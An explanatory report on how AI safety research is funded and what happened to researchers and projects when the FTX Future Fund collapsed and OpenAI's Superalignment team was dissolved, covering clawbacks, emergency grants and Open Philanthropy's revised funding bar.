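# What happens to AI safety researchers and research directions when a funder suddenly withdraws

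## Who pays for AI alignment research, and how can that support end?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities. A standard alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it works only while people can judge those answers. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the method will not scale because people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves.

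Alignment research requires salaries and, for experiments, computing power. For most of the field's short history, a few organizations paid for both, and two of them stopped abruptly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable fund collapsed with it. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up less than a year earlier to align systems smarter than people. Both organizations had drawn people towards particular lines of work and left researchers with unfinished projects.

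Foundations have paid for much of the research done outside companies. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the second largest in 2023, with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Smaller funds often pass on money from bigger ones. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in individuals and small projects, got roughly 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

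Some funds also use regranting, in which a fund gives an outside person a budget and that person picks the recipients. Each resulting award is a regrant. FTX's charity tried this on a large scale. Its announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), described a first cohort of 21 part-time grantmakers, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars and about six months to spend them.

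AI companies employ alignment researchers and occasionally fund people outside. Governments run grant programmes, such as the one the US National Science Foundation put $20 million into for 2023 and 2024. Universities pay professors and doctoral students, though many of the best-known academic safety groups have relied on the same few foundations as the rest of the field. A quarter of the National Science Foundation money came from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher with two nominal funders could still depend on one donor for both grants.

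### How much money there was

In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million. For 2024, public grant records and announced programmes add up to about $111 million.

| Source | Estimated AI safety funding, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m |
| National Science Foundation programme | $10m |
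| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute (a non-profit) | $5m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m |
| AI Safety Fund (run for a group of AI companies) | $3m |
| Manifund (a regranting and crowdfunding site) | $1.5m |
| Other | $1m |

Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of funding for AI alignment research. OpenAI's outside grants were the fourth-largest source, at nearly 9%. That same year, the company closed the team the grants were attached to.

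The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the least certain. It is based on a total of $19.9 million across all causes, but the fund's own chart shows that it gave $41 million in 2024, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). If two-thirds of the larger sum also went to AI safety, the overall 2024 total would be closer to $125 million.

The total omits company salaries, which are a bigger gap. An estimate based on a rough headcount of safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture puts company spending at about $32 million a year around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That is probably low, because it assumes the overheads of non-profits, which use far less computing power. The overall total also omits most private donations and ordinary university money, as well as research on nearer-term problems such as privacy and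 bias. It counts all of Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, though the grant ran for five years. All these sums are small by later standards (Coefficient Giving alone gave about $409 million in 2025), so the loss of one funder mattered a good deal.

### How each form of support can fail

A grant is *committed* when the funder promises it and *paid* when the money reaches the recipient's account. Before payment, the donor may go bankrupt or change its mind. Manifund records that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had already published, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. Even after payment, a bankrupt donor's estate can make a legal demand for the money's return, known as a clawback.

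Other funding ends more quietly. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have provided it. A funder can also stay open but raise its funding bar, the minimum value for money it requires to make a grant, and then turn down a project it would have renewed a year earlier. How much this hurts a person or organisation depends on their runway, which is how long they can keep working with the money they have.

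A salary is usually safer for the researcher, but an employer can close a team and keep its members, who are then still paid but may have to stop their research. Computing power is even easier to take away, because a company normally allocates it internally and for short periods. Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team's ordinary computing budget was reassessed every quarter. Outside donors also give computing power, as the chipmaker Nvidia promised to do in October 2026, but this doesn't cover a researcher's living expenses.

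Prizes pay researchers only after they produce results, so they bear the cost and risk until then. If the sponsor disappears between the announcement and the award, nobody owes them a salary for the work they have done. The prize amount may also be uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections between AI companies, and the upper end depends partly on other funders contributing.

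A company keeps the money from an equity investment, but it eventually needs revenue or another round of investment, and either can pull its research towards products. If the investor fails, the investor's shares in the company go to whoever buys them from the bankruptcy estate.

All of these count here as funder withdrawal, meaning the end of support that researchers had been promised or had planned on, whatever the cause.

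### The two withdrawals

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, with money mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It set the team a four-year goal and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. On 14 December 2023, it added the Fast Grants scheme for outside researchers. By 17 May 2024, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024), OpenAI had dissolved the team as a separate unit. The company said it was integrating the group into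 its wider research.

FTX was an outside donor, while Superalignment was a company's own team. At its launch, FTX's Future Fund listed AI among several interests, including biological risk, economic growth and relations between great powers, and it made both grants and investments. Its AI grantees mostly had their own employers and ideas, and had little in common except their funder. When the money went, they could, in principle, take the same proposals to another funder. The Superalignment team worked on one connected programme using the company's models and machines, so its members could take little except their knowledge with them if they left. The outside recipients of Fast Grants were in a position closer to that of FTX's grantees, except that their funder remained solvent.

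The FTX case is mainly evidence about people and projects that lose their funding, and the OpenAI case about a research programme that loses its host organisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner was involved in both. He signed the Future Fund's resignation letter and, eight months later, was listed as a contributor to OpenAI's announcement of the new team.

### People, agendas and bandwagons

A *stranded researcher* is someone who has committed time to a project, or changed jobs or moved for it, before its promised support stops or fails to arrive. This includes someone who resigned from a job because of an award letter, but not an applicant who never heard back. A *research agenda* is a set of linked questions and methods that a group pursues over several years. It becomes an *orphaned agenda* when it loses its main funder or leading team and no successor is evident.

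The third term, *research bandwagon*, comes from the sociology of science. Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), defined a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Her example was the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. She found that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because others had. Here the term has a narrower meaning, the rapid gathering of researchers on one direction after a funder commits to it.

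Money was only part of Fujimura's explanation for the spread of oncogene research. The research also spread as a package of theory and standardised techniques that many laboratories could adopt and turn into feasible projects. A research direction with methods like that might well outlast its first funder, while one that people joined mostly for the grants has less to sustain it.

Fujimura also stressed that changing direction is expensive because it takes new skills, staff and equipment. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an extreme case, in which scientists choose between two risky fields for career reasons and can never switch. Under some conditions, they all choose the same field. Alignment researchers can retrain, so the model overstates how stuck they are, but it shows how a bandwagon can form among people who are each choosing sensibly,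 and why they may find it hard to leave.

### Telling whether a direction stalled, migrated or persisted

Three outcomes are possible for a research direction after a withdrawal, and three kinds of fact separate them.

| | Who pays | Who works on it | What new results appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stall** | Nobody | The original people have turned to other subjects, and few others have come | Little beyond work already under way |
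| **Migrate** | Another funder or institution | Some of the original people, or a new team with the same questions | Work begun in the new home |
| **Persist** | Nobody in particular; savings, day jobs or general university funds carry it | Scattered people, often part-time | Work begun after the withdrawal, usually on a smaller scale |

The outcomes for researchers and for their agendas need separate assessments. If a rival laboratory hires a researcher to do something else, the researcher has a job but the agenda has stalled. An agenda's methods can also be taken up by strangers after their inventors have left the field. Some cases will be borderline, especially when a direction continues under a new name. Its questions and methods are then better evidence than its name of whether it has survived.

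The "new results" column is the easiest to misread, because papers appear long after a project starts. Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, examined 27,016 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that the first publication came on average 15.2 months after the start. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal grants, checked older awards and found that publications typically peaked two to four years after the start and then gradually declined.

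At the average lag of 15 months, a project that began the day before the Future Fund's staff resigned would have produced its first paper in February 2024. The lag in alignment is probably shorter, because machine learning researchers post their work online quickly. Still, papers published in the year after a funder withdraws mostly report work it had already paid for, so they would appear even if research in that direction had stopped. Better evidence that the research is continuing would be projects that began after the withdrawal, acknowledgements that name a new funder, or first-time authors.

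Survivorship bias also makes the outcomes look better than they were. Projects that found new money have websites, staff and papers, while a project that ended may have left only a line in an old list of grants, and its author may have changed careers without writing about it. A study of how today's organisations survived a funder's withdrawal will therefore miss most of those that didn't. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the list of grants the funder promised and tracing each one forward. For FTX, this requires archived copies, since the Future Fund's website and grant database have gone offline.

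A grant with no visible output was not necessarily cut short, because plenty of fully funded research also goes unpublished. *Assessing the quality of studies funded by the Israel National Institute* found that 37% of the 364 studies that an Israeli health-policy institute funded between 2010 and 2020 led to no peer-reviewed publication. Riley and colleagues found that only 2.4% of the much larger American grants they studied had produced no papers after five years, but they counted any paper that cited the grant, however loosely related. The unpublished share for small AI safety awards to individuals is probably closer to the Israeli figure, and much of the work these awards fund appears in forum posts that no publication database covers.

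## What did the FTX Future Fund promise to AI safety, and what was lost?

The Future Fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). Its staff treated 2022 as a trial of new ways to make grants. By mid-June they had tried an open call for applications and a regranting programme, and had also picked some grants themselves in the usual way.

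The open call began on 28 February 2022 and lasted three weeks. The staff published examples of projects they wanted to fund, kept the application short and publicized the call on Twitter. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69 of them, about 4%, at a cost of $27 million. The staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected and had no plans to repeat it in the following months.

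In early April the fund expanded the regranting programme from its small first cohort to more than 100 people and set aside over $100 million for it. Budgets now started at $100,000, and most were towards the lower end of the range. Regrantors sent promising projects to the fund, whose staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually decided within 72 hours. More than 60 other people, called grant recommenders, could propose projects through a quick form but had no budget of their own. The fund based regrantors' pay partly on whether it later supported the projects they had started, which gave them a reason to look for people who could begin on a small grant and come back for a larger one.

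| How the fund chose | All awards | Value | AI awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff choice | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| Total, mid-June 2022 | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

(The rows don't quite add up because the fund rounded its figures.)

AI received more awards than any other area but came third by value, behind biological risk and effective altruism, the movement for cost-effective giving in which Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor. The staff put more than half of the fund's money into projects they chose themselves, and they expected the best of these to find money elsewhere anyway. Only one of the projects they chose was for AI. Nearly all the AI awards came through regranting and the open call, which were partly meant to reach projects the staff would otherwise never have heard of. If those methods worked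 as intended, many AI grantees were people whom other funders didn't know either.

### Small grants and short runways

Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and together they came to only about $2 million. The fund gave no such breakdown for AI alone, but its public list includes many AI awards that paid one person for a few months. Someone living on a grant like this had little other money to live on. One award provided $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, another $50,000 for six months, and a third $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley.

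A $5 million award to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit from language models, skews the average size of an AI regrant. If the June figures include that award, which seems likely, the other 59 regrants averaged about $100,000.

The Future Fund also promised large grants to universities, including $1.5 million to Cornell's mathematics department for alignment theory and $800,000 and $600,000 to two projects at the University of California, Berkeley. Howcroft counted more than $13 million for university-linked research across all subjects. A professor who loses a grant normally keeps their salary, but a student or assistant paid from it may not. The dollar totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people were exposed, because those with the least to fall back on often had the smallest awards.

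Someone who received a three-month grant in June had probably spent it by the time FTX failed, and was owed nothing. But they lost the chance of a renewal, which the fund was designed to offer.

### Promised money and paid money

Published totals for FTX's support of AI safety differ widely. The fund itself counted $20 million by mid-June. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used the fund's grants database to estimate $32 million from February to August. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, cited a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations.

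| Amount | Up to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | June 2022 | Future Fund awards for AI |
| $32m | August 2022 | Estimated Future Fund awards for AI safety |
| $132m | June 2022 | Future Fund awards in all areas |
| Over $160m | September 2022 | Future Fund commitments in all areas |
| Over $530m | December 2022 | Everything FTX and its associates gave or promised to AI groups, including $500m invested in Anthropic |

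These figures are more consistent than they look. Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the $530 million. Without it, about $30 million remains, which matches the amount earmarked for AI safety according to the newsletter and is close to McAleese's estimate. The difference between $20 million and $32 million comes mostly from two more months of grantmaking.

None of these totals shows how much money the fund actually paid out. McAleese and Howcroft worked from lists of awards the fund had announced, though both describe the sums as donated or spent. Howcroft's article includes a Cambridge doctoral student whose $158,000 award was still unpaid in November. McAleese acknowledges that the $32 million is too high if many grants went unpaid. There seems to be no public total for the AI grants that FTX committed but never paid, so any precise figure for the loss is a guess.

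The grants that researchers might have received later were probably the bigger loss for the field. The fund awarded $32 million to AI safety in about six months, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy, which spent $46 million in the whole of 2023. This comparison slightly overstates the fund's pace, because some of its awards covered two or three years and a new fund may start with a burst of grants. Still, anyone planning a career in alignment in the summer of 2022 could reasonably have expected two very large funders.

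### The resignation

Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Foundation, signed the resignation letter of 10 November 2022 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill. Besides warning about committed grants, they wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental doubts about the legitimacy of the business funding them. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions, but only in a personal capacity.

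That left people who were waiting for a payment with nobody at the fund to ask. A few days later, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts online as Molly, explained these grantees' legal position in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A grantee with a binding agreement might count as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone who is owed money by the bankrupt company but has no claim on any particular asset. Such a grantee could file a claim, but the counsel warned that there might be nothing left to pay it. Many people who had already received their money worried that they might have to give it back.

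### How a clawback works

FTX had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue. But the FTX Examiner (2024), an independent investigator appointed in the bankruptcy case, reported that the charity's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. FTX's bankruptcy estate therefore had a clear interest in the grants, since an estate is everything the failed company owns, managed for the benefit of the people it owes.

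US law gives a bankruptcy estate two main ways to recover past payments. The first, a preference claim, covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing and is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors at the expense of the rest. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* gives the filing date as 11 November 2022 for every FTX company but one, which filed three days later. For the companies that filed on 11 November, the 90-day period began on 13 August.

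It was never clear that preference claims would work against grants. In the comments on *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, one person had heard from lawyers that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another replied that a demand letter costs little, so the estate would probably send one whatever its chances in court. Commenters also discussed a possible defence, that the grantee had given FTX something of value in exchange. That defence is difficult to make because charitable work, however useful, puts no money back into the estate.

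The estate can bring a fraudulent-transfer claim over payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and over older payments under some state laws. It must show either that the company made the payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent because of the payment. The recipient need not have done anything wrong. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, so every grant it paid fell within the two years. A payment made in September was easier to challenge than one made in May, but the estate could pursue both, and in either case it had to make a claim and win or settle it. McAleese therefore overstates the significance of 11 August in writing that many donations made after that date had to be returned.

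A bankruptcy estate usually begins with a letter demanding the money back, although it can go straight to court. If it sues, the recipient can raise defences, negotiate or go to trial. A recipient who ignores the suit will probably lose by default. The estate can also pursue people who received the money indirectly, such as a researcher paid by an FTX-funded charity.

The estate had until November 2024, two years after the filing, to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post from January 2025, says the estate could have asked for more time but apparently did not. A demand letter did not extend the deadline. After it passed, the only US recipients still at risk were those the estate had already sued and those who had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that suspends the time limit during negotiations. Foreign law may allow longer, and one grantee in New Zealand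 expected to wait six years to be certain.

To see how these rules could affect one person, suppose the fund awards a hypothetical researcher $100,000 for ten months of work at $10,000 a month, starting in mid-July 2022.

| Part of the award | What happened to it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Paid on 15 July, 119 days before the filing | The estate can bring a fraudulent-transfer claim |
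| $30,000 | Paid on 1 September, 71 days before the filing | The estate can bring either kind of claim |
| $20,000 | Never paid | The researcher may be able to claim it as an unsecured creditor |

By the middle of November she has spent $40,000 and has $40,000 left. The estate could demand up to $80,000. Having spent the money on the agreed research would help her case, but she could still lose. If the estate settled for half, she would have to hand over the remaining $40,000.

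The risk of a clawback affects the research well before any settlement. Without that risk, she could spend the $40,000 on four more months of work and stop two months short of her plan. If she is cautious and leaves the money untouched, she stops at once and six months of work go undone, three times as much as the missing $20,000 would have paid for.

The estate probably wouldn't have sued over a grant of this size, but she couldn't have known that. In February 2023, FTX publicly asked recipients to return their money by the end of the month. A lawyer Howcroft interviewed that April said that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many were waiting. By May 2024 the letters had reached people with much smaller grants, and Molly reported in *FTX Examiner Report* knowing of many people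 with grants under $50,000 who had received one. The estate's lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in, but the FTX Examiner gave no cut-off, so people with small grants couldn't tell whether they were safe. One commenter on the January 2025 post gave away all of a small grant after the deadline had passed.

### What the recipients did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would return all of it, because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if it legally did not. ARC set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly, and said it might change its mind if customers got their money back some other way. In 2024 it returned the grant, less legal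 and administrative costs. ARC called its decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters ready to replace the funding. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent theirs.

Lightcone Infrastructure was one of those. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where much alignment research first appears. Its head, Oliver Habryka, said Lightcone had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it on those sites and on shared offices by the time FTX collapsed. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone then had, or 17.5 cents for each dollar received. The estate turned the offer down without making a counter-offer.

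The estate then sued, and a court summoned Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, in May 2024. The estate also wanted $1 million that FTX had paid as a deposit on a hotel. In its filings, the estate called the deposit an unrepaid loan, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*. Habryka said that the company handling the sale still had the money and that it had never been Lightcone's. The estate also accused the parent charity of ignoring it for months in 2023. Habryka conceded that he had not answered some messages, on the advice of several lawyers, and came to think the advice was mistaken. At the time, he said Lightcone would fight the case.

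Lightcone had also tried to raise money specifically to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused to give any for that purpose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. The refusal is understandable, since money from Open Philanthropy's AI safety budget would have gone to a cryptocurrency exchange's creditors. But it meant Lightcone had to face the claim with whatever money it had left.

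Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed several effective altruism projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and was only partly concerned with AI. It repaid all the money it had received from FTX in 2022, and its *EV updates* put the settlement at $26,786,503. The repayment came from FTX's own money or from donors who had agreed to this use, so new donations did not go to the estate. At the same time, Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects into separate legal entities, partly because FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of keeping them together more obvious.

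In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is about a fifth of McAleese's estimate for all the fund's AI safety grants. In the motion, the estate requested information about payments and contracts but did not demand the money back. It is unclear whether the group later repaid any of it.

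Recipients that had already passed the money on were not protected either. The charity evaluator GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another non-profit and sent it to aid charities in May 2022. Two years later, GiveWell paid the estate $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds, which spared those charities a claim from the estate. GiveWell and the other non-profit had each agreed to cover half the grant, less costs.

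The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 non-profits, which had together received over $200 million from FTX. By March 2024 the lawyers had collected about $70 million from just over 50 of them without going to court. If that total includes the Effective Ventures settlement, that one organisation supplied more than a third of it.

Habryka thinks the law treats charities too harshly. A 1998 US statute protects some charitable gifts by individuals who later go bankrupt, and he would extend it to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors. The same commenter argued that a charity at least got some useful work out of the money, while FTX's victims got nothing. This argument was strong when customers seemed to have lost their savings, but it weakened in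 October 2024, when, as Knauth reported for Reuters, the court approved a plan to repay them in full from $16 billion of recovered assets. ARC and Effective Ventures had already made their decisions by then, under much more pessimistic assumptions.

### The Anthropic shares

The largest sum FTX put into AI was its $500 million investment in Anthropic, more than 15 times McAleese's estimate for the Future Fund's AI safety grants. Anthropic had given FTX shares in return and did not have to pay the money back. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for well over what FTX had paid, and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

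Most of the Future Fund's AI awards were grants, which left FTX's bankruptcy estate with no asset to sell. The estate could recover the money only from the recipients or from whoever received it next.

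## What happened to the researchers who had counted on FTX money?

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on $158,000 that the Future Fund had promised him. His fees were about £27,000 a year, and he planned to live on another £18,000. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, the grant would have covered a little under three of the four years he expected to need. He had received nothing by November but thought the money would come in time for his first bill at the end of term. When he saw the news about FTX, he didn't at first realise that it affected him.

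His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another funder. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. The deadline came less than twelve weeks after the fund's staff resigned, and for about the first seven of those weeks Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining funder, had paused most of its new grants.

Kettnaker's case is the best documented, though his subject is on the edge of AI safety. Few alignment researchers have publicly described losing an FTX grant, perhaps because the estate's lawyers could have used what they wrote against them. The other accounts are short, and not all come from AI researchers. One grantee had quit her job and moved to another country because she was counting on FTX money, and then had to move home and start again. Another had no job and was paying rent from a grant that the estate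 might reclaim. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, by someone who worked for other organisations, recounts learning on 9 November that the fund had halted its payouts, a day before its staff resigned.

Howcroft found announcements of grants above $100,000 to at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge. She did not report what most of them did next, and those four universities did not answer her questions. Besides Kettnaker, she spoke to a student in the US who had received more than $150,000 and was trying to return it. The student thought, based on the size of online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That seems high, since the fund had made only 262 awards of all kinds by mid-June. However, some grantees planned to pass money on to others.

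### The emergency schemes

Help came quickly. Three days after the resignations, a small organisation called Nonlinear offered bridge funding to Future Fund grantees. Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022), in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, said that the application form took less than ten minutes and that none of the money would come from FTX. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees on 16 November. Five days later, High Impact Professionals (2022), in *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, offered to introduce grantees to employers. In a forum post, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed organisations to its existing scheme for quick grants.

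| Scheme | Who could apply | Money available | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Future Fund grantees with an urgent need | Under $10,000 each | About 10 approvals from about 40 applications by early December 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | FTX grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community | No announced budget | $753,162 for individuals' career transitions; no overall total |
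| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Charities and projects hosted by charities | About $4m at first, doubled after FTX's collapse and shared with other applicants | No separate figure for FTX grantees |
| High Impact Professionals | FTX grantees looking for work | None | Number of jobs found unknown in April 2023 |

Nonlinear's applicants were often desperate. Minh Nguyen, a Nonlinear intern, wrote in the comments on the announcement that about eight of them needed an answer within a week, and one within three days. If the ten or so grants Nonlinear had approved by early December were all within the limit, they totaled less than $100,000. Nonlinear paid for them from its operating budget and individual donations, although according to Nguyen it had itself lost $250,000 in FTX funding.

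Open Philanthropy's offer was potentially much bigger. Grantees could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, if they wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors, or if the collapse had otherwise disrupted their funding. Open Philanthropy would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise judge these requests like any others, and it warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. Applicants without a deadline could expect to wait up to six weeks, or longer if their case was borderline.

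The only published result is Open Philanthropy's figure of $753,162 for the career transition plans of "a number of" grantees. At $25,000 a person, that would have supported about 30 people. The sum excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy lists with its other awards. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) mentioned the programme but gave no total. Five months after the call, a forum user asked how many grants it had produced, but nobody replied in the thread. Open Philanthropy may therefore have spent far more than $753,162 on FTX's grantees. But the money that can be traced helped people plan their next career step, which for some probably meant leaving the project FTX had agreed to fund.

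The Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants came from about 20 volunteers, who each had a budget to spend without waiting for the fund's twice-yearly round. According to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, a volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how their grants are valued in the main round. People working alone were eligible only if a charity agreed to host their project. The scheme's bigger budget seems to have brought forward money from the next regular round, so it may have added little to the total.

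By April 2023 High Impact Professionals had sent its list of candidates to many organisations but did not know whether any had hired them. It considered a survey costly and had put other work first. Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022) announced another scheme in *AI Safety Microgrant Round*. It was open to small projects that aimed to bring people into the field, including projects that FTX had not funded.

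A grantee who took emergency money might still lose it to the estate. One commenter on Nonlinear's announcement asked what would happen to an organisation that had spent half its FTX grant and then received a bridge grant, since the estate could demand the full FTX grant back from whatever was in the account. Another replied that clawbacks take months or years, by which time the emergency money ought to have been spent. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to cover grantees' clawback costs. A commenter there pointed out that a student with no savings is hardly worth suing unless a wealthy funder has guaranteed to cover those costs.

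### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new bar

FTX's grantees were turning to Open Philanthropy, which had more than enough money to take over the AI safety grants FTX had promised. It recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022. But Berger wrote that its available assets had lost almost half their value that year, largely because of the fall in the stock market.

Open Philanthropy responded in November 2022 by pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, said it would have to choose among more projects now that FTX's grantees needed money too. Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen and the field had grown, which were further reasons to raise its funding bar. He made exceptions for urgent requests that were very likely to succeed, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy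 would also keep its existing commitments and pay what its core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruption.

The pause lasted until around the end of December. Karnofsky (2023) then explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar for "longtermist" grants, those meant to improve the long-run future, including its AI safety grants.

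Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX's funders. They were supposed to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, using rough impact estimates and their own judgement, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Staff sometimes split a large grant into parts, because the first $1 million given to a project may do much more good than the second.

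Karnofsky's team then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital every year uses it up in about 20 years. Spending 5.5% makes it last about 50 years, and at a little under 5% it never runs out. The team assumed that longtermist work would get between 30% and 50% of the money, and chose to spend at roughly half the rate that would use up the capital in 20 years.

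To connect the ranking to the budget, they divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tiers 1 through 4. They would also fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted to longtermist projects in the previous 18 months would have met the new standard outright. About 30% fell in tier 5, and the remaining 30% would have failed. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified. He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise because so many good projects now lacked funding.

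These percentages describe Open Philanthropy's own grants, so an FTX grantee could not treat them as odds of success. The odds were probably worse for many of the people FTX had found through regranting, who had often been chosen because other funders didn't know them and had been vetted only quickly. The condition on tier 5 also worked against them, because investigating a $30,000 grant to a stranger takes less time than investigating a $3 million grant, but far more than a hundredth of the time.

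Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers, so applicants couldn't check how they had been rated. Several people who ran organisations, including Habryka, said they would be happy to have their ratings made public. Others objected that readers would mistake a rating of one grant for a judgment of the whole organisation, and that a list made quickly for internal use might be off by a tier in either direction.

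Commenters on the November announcement also disagreed about whether the bar should rise so soon. One argued that the people, ideas and vetting behind FTX's grants were still there, so an extra dollar should now do more good, and suggested asking the fund's former staff which grants they were keenest on. Another thought some of the projects did not deserve to continue and proposed three months of pay to help people move on. Bridge grants to good projects made sense if new donors were coming, but otherwise would only have delayed their closure. Open Philanthropy had little reason in early 2023 to count on new donors.

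### The shortage at the Long-Term Future Fund

The other obvious source of small grants was the Long-Term Future Fund, where demand was rising. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. Under both restrictions, only about 43% of the earlier grants would have gone ahead without delay.

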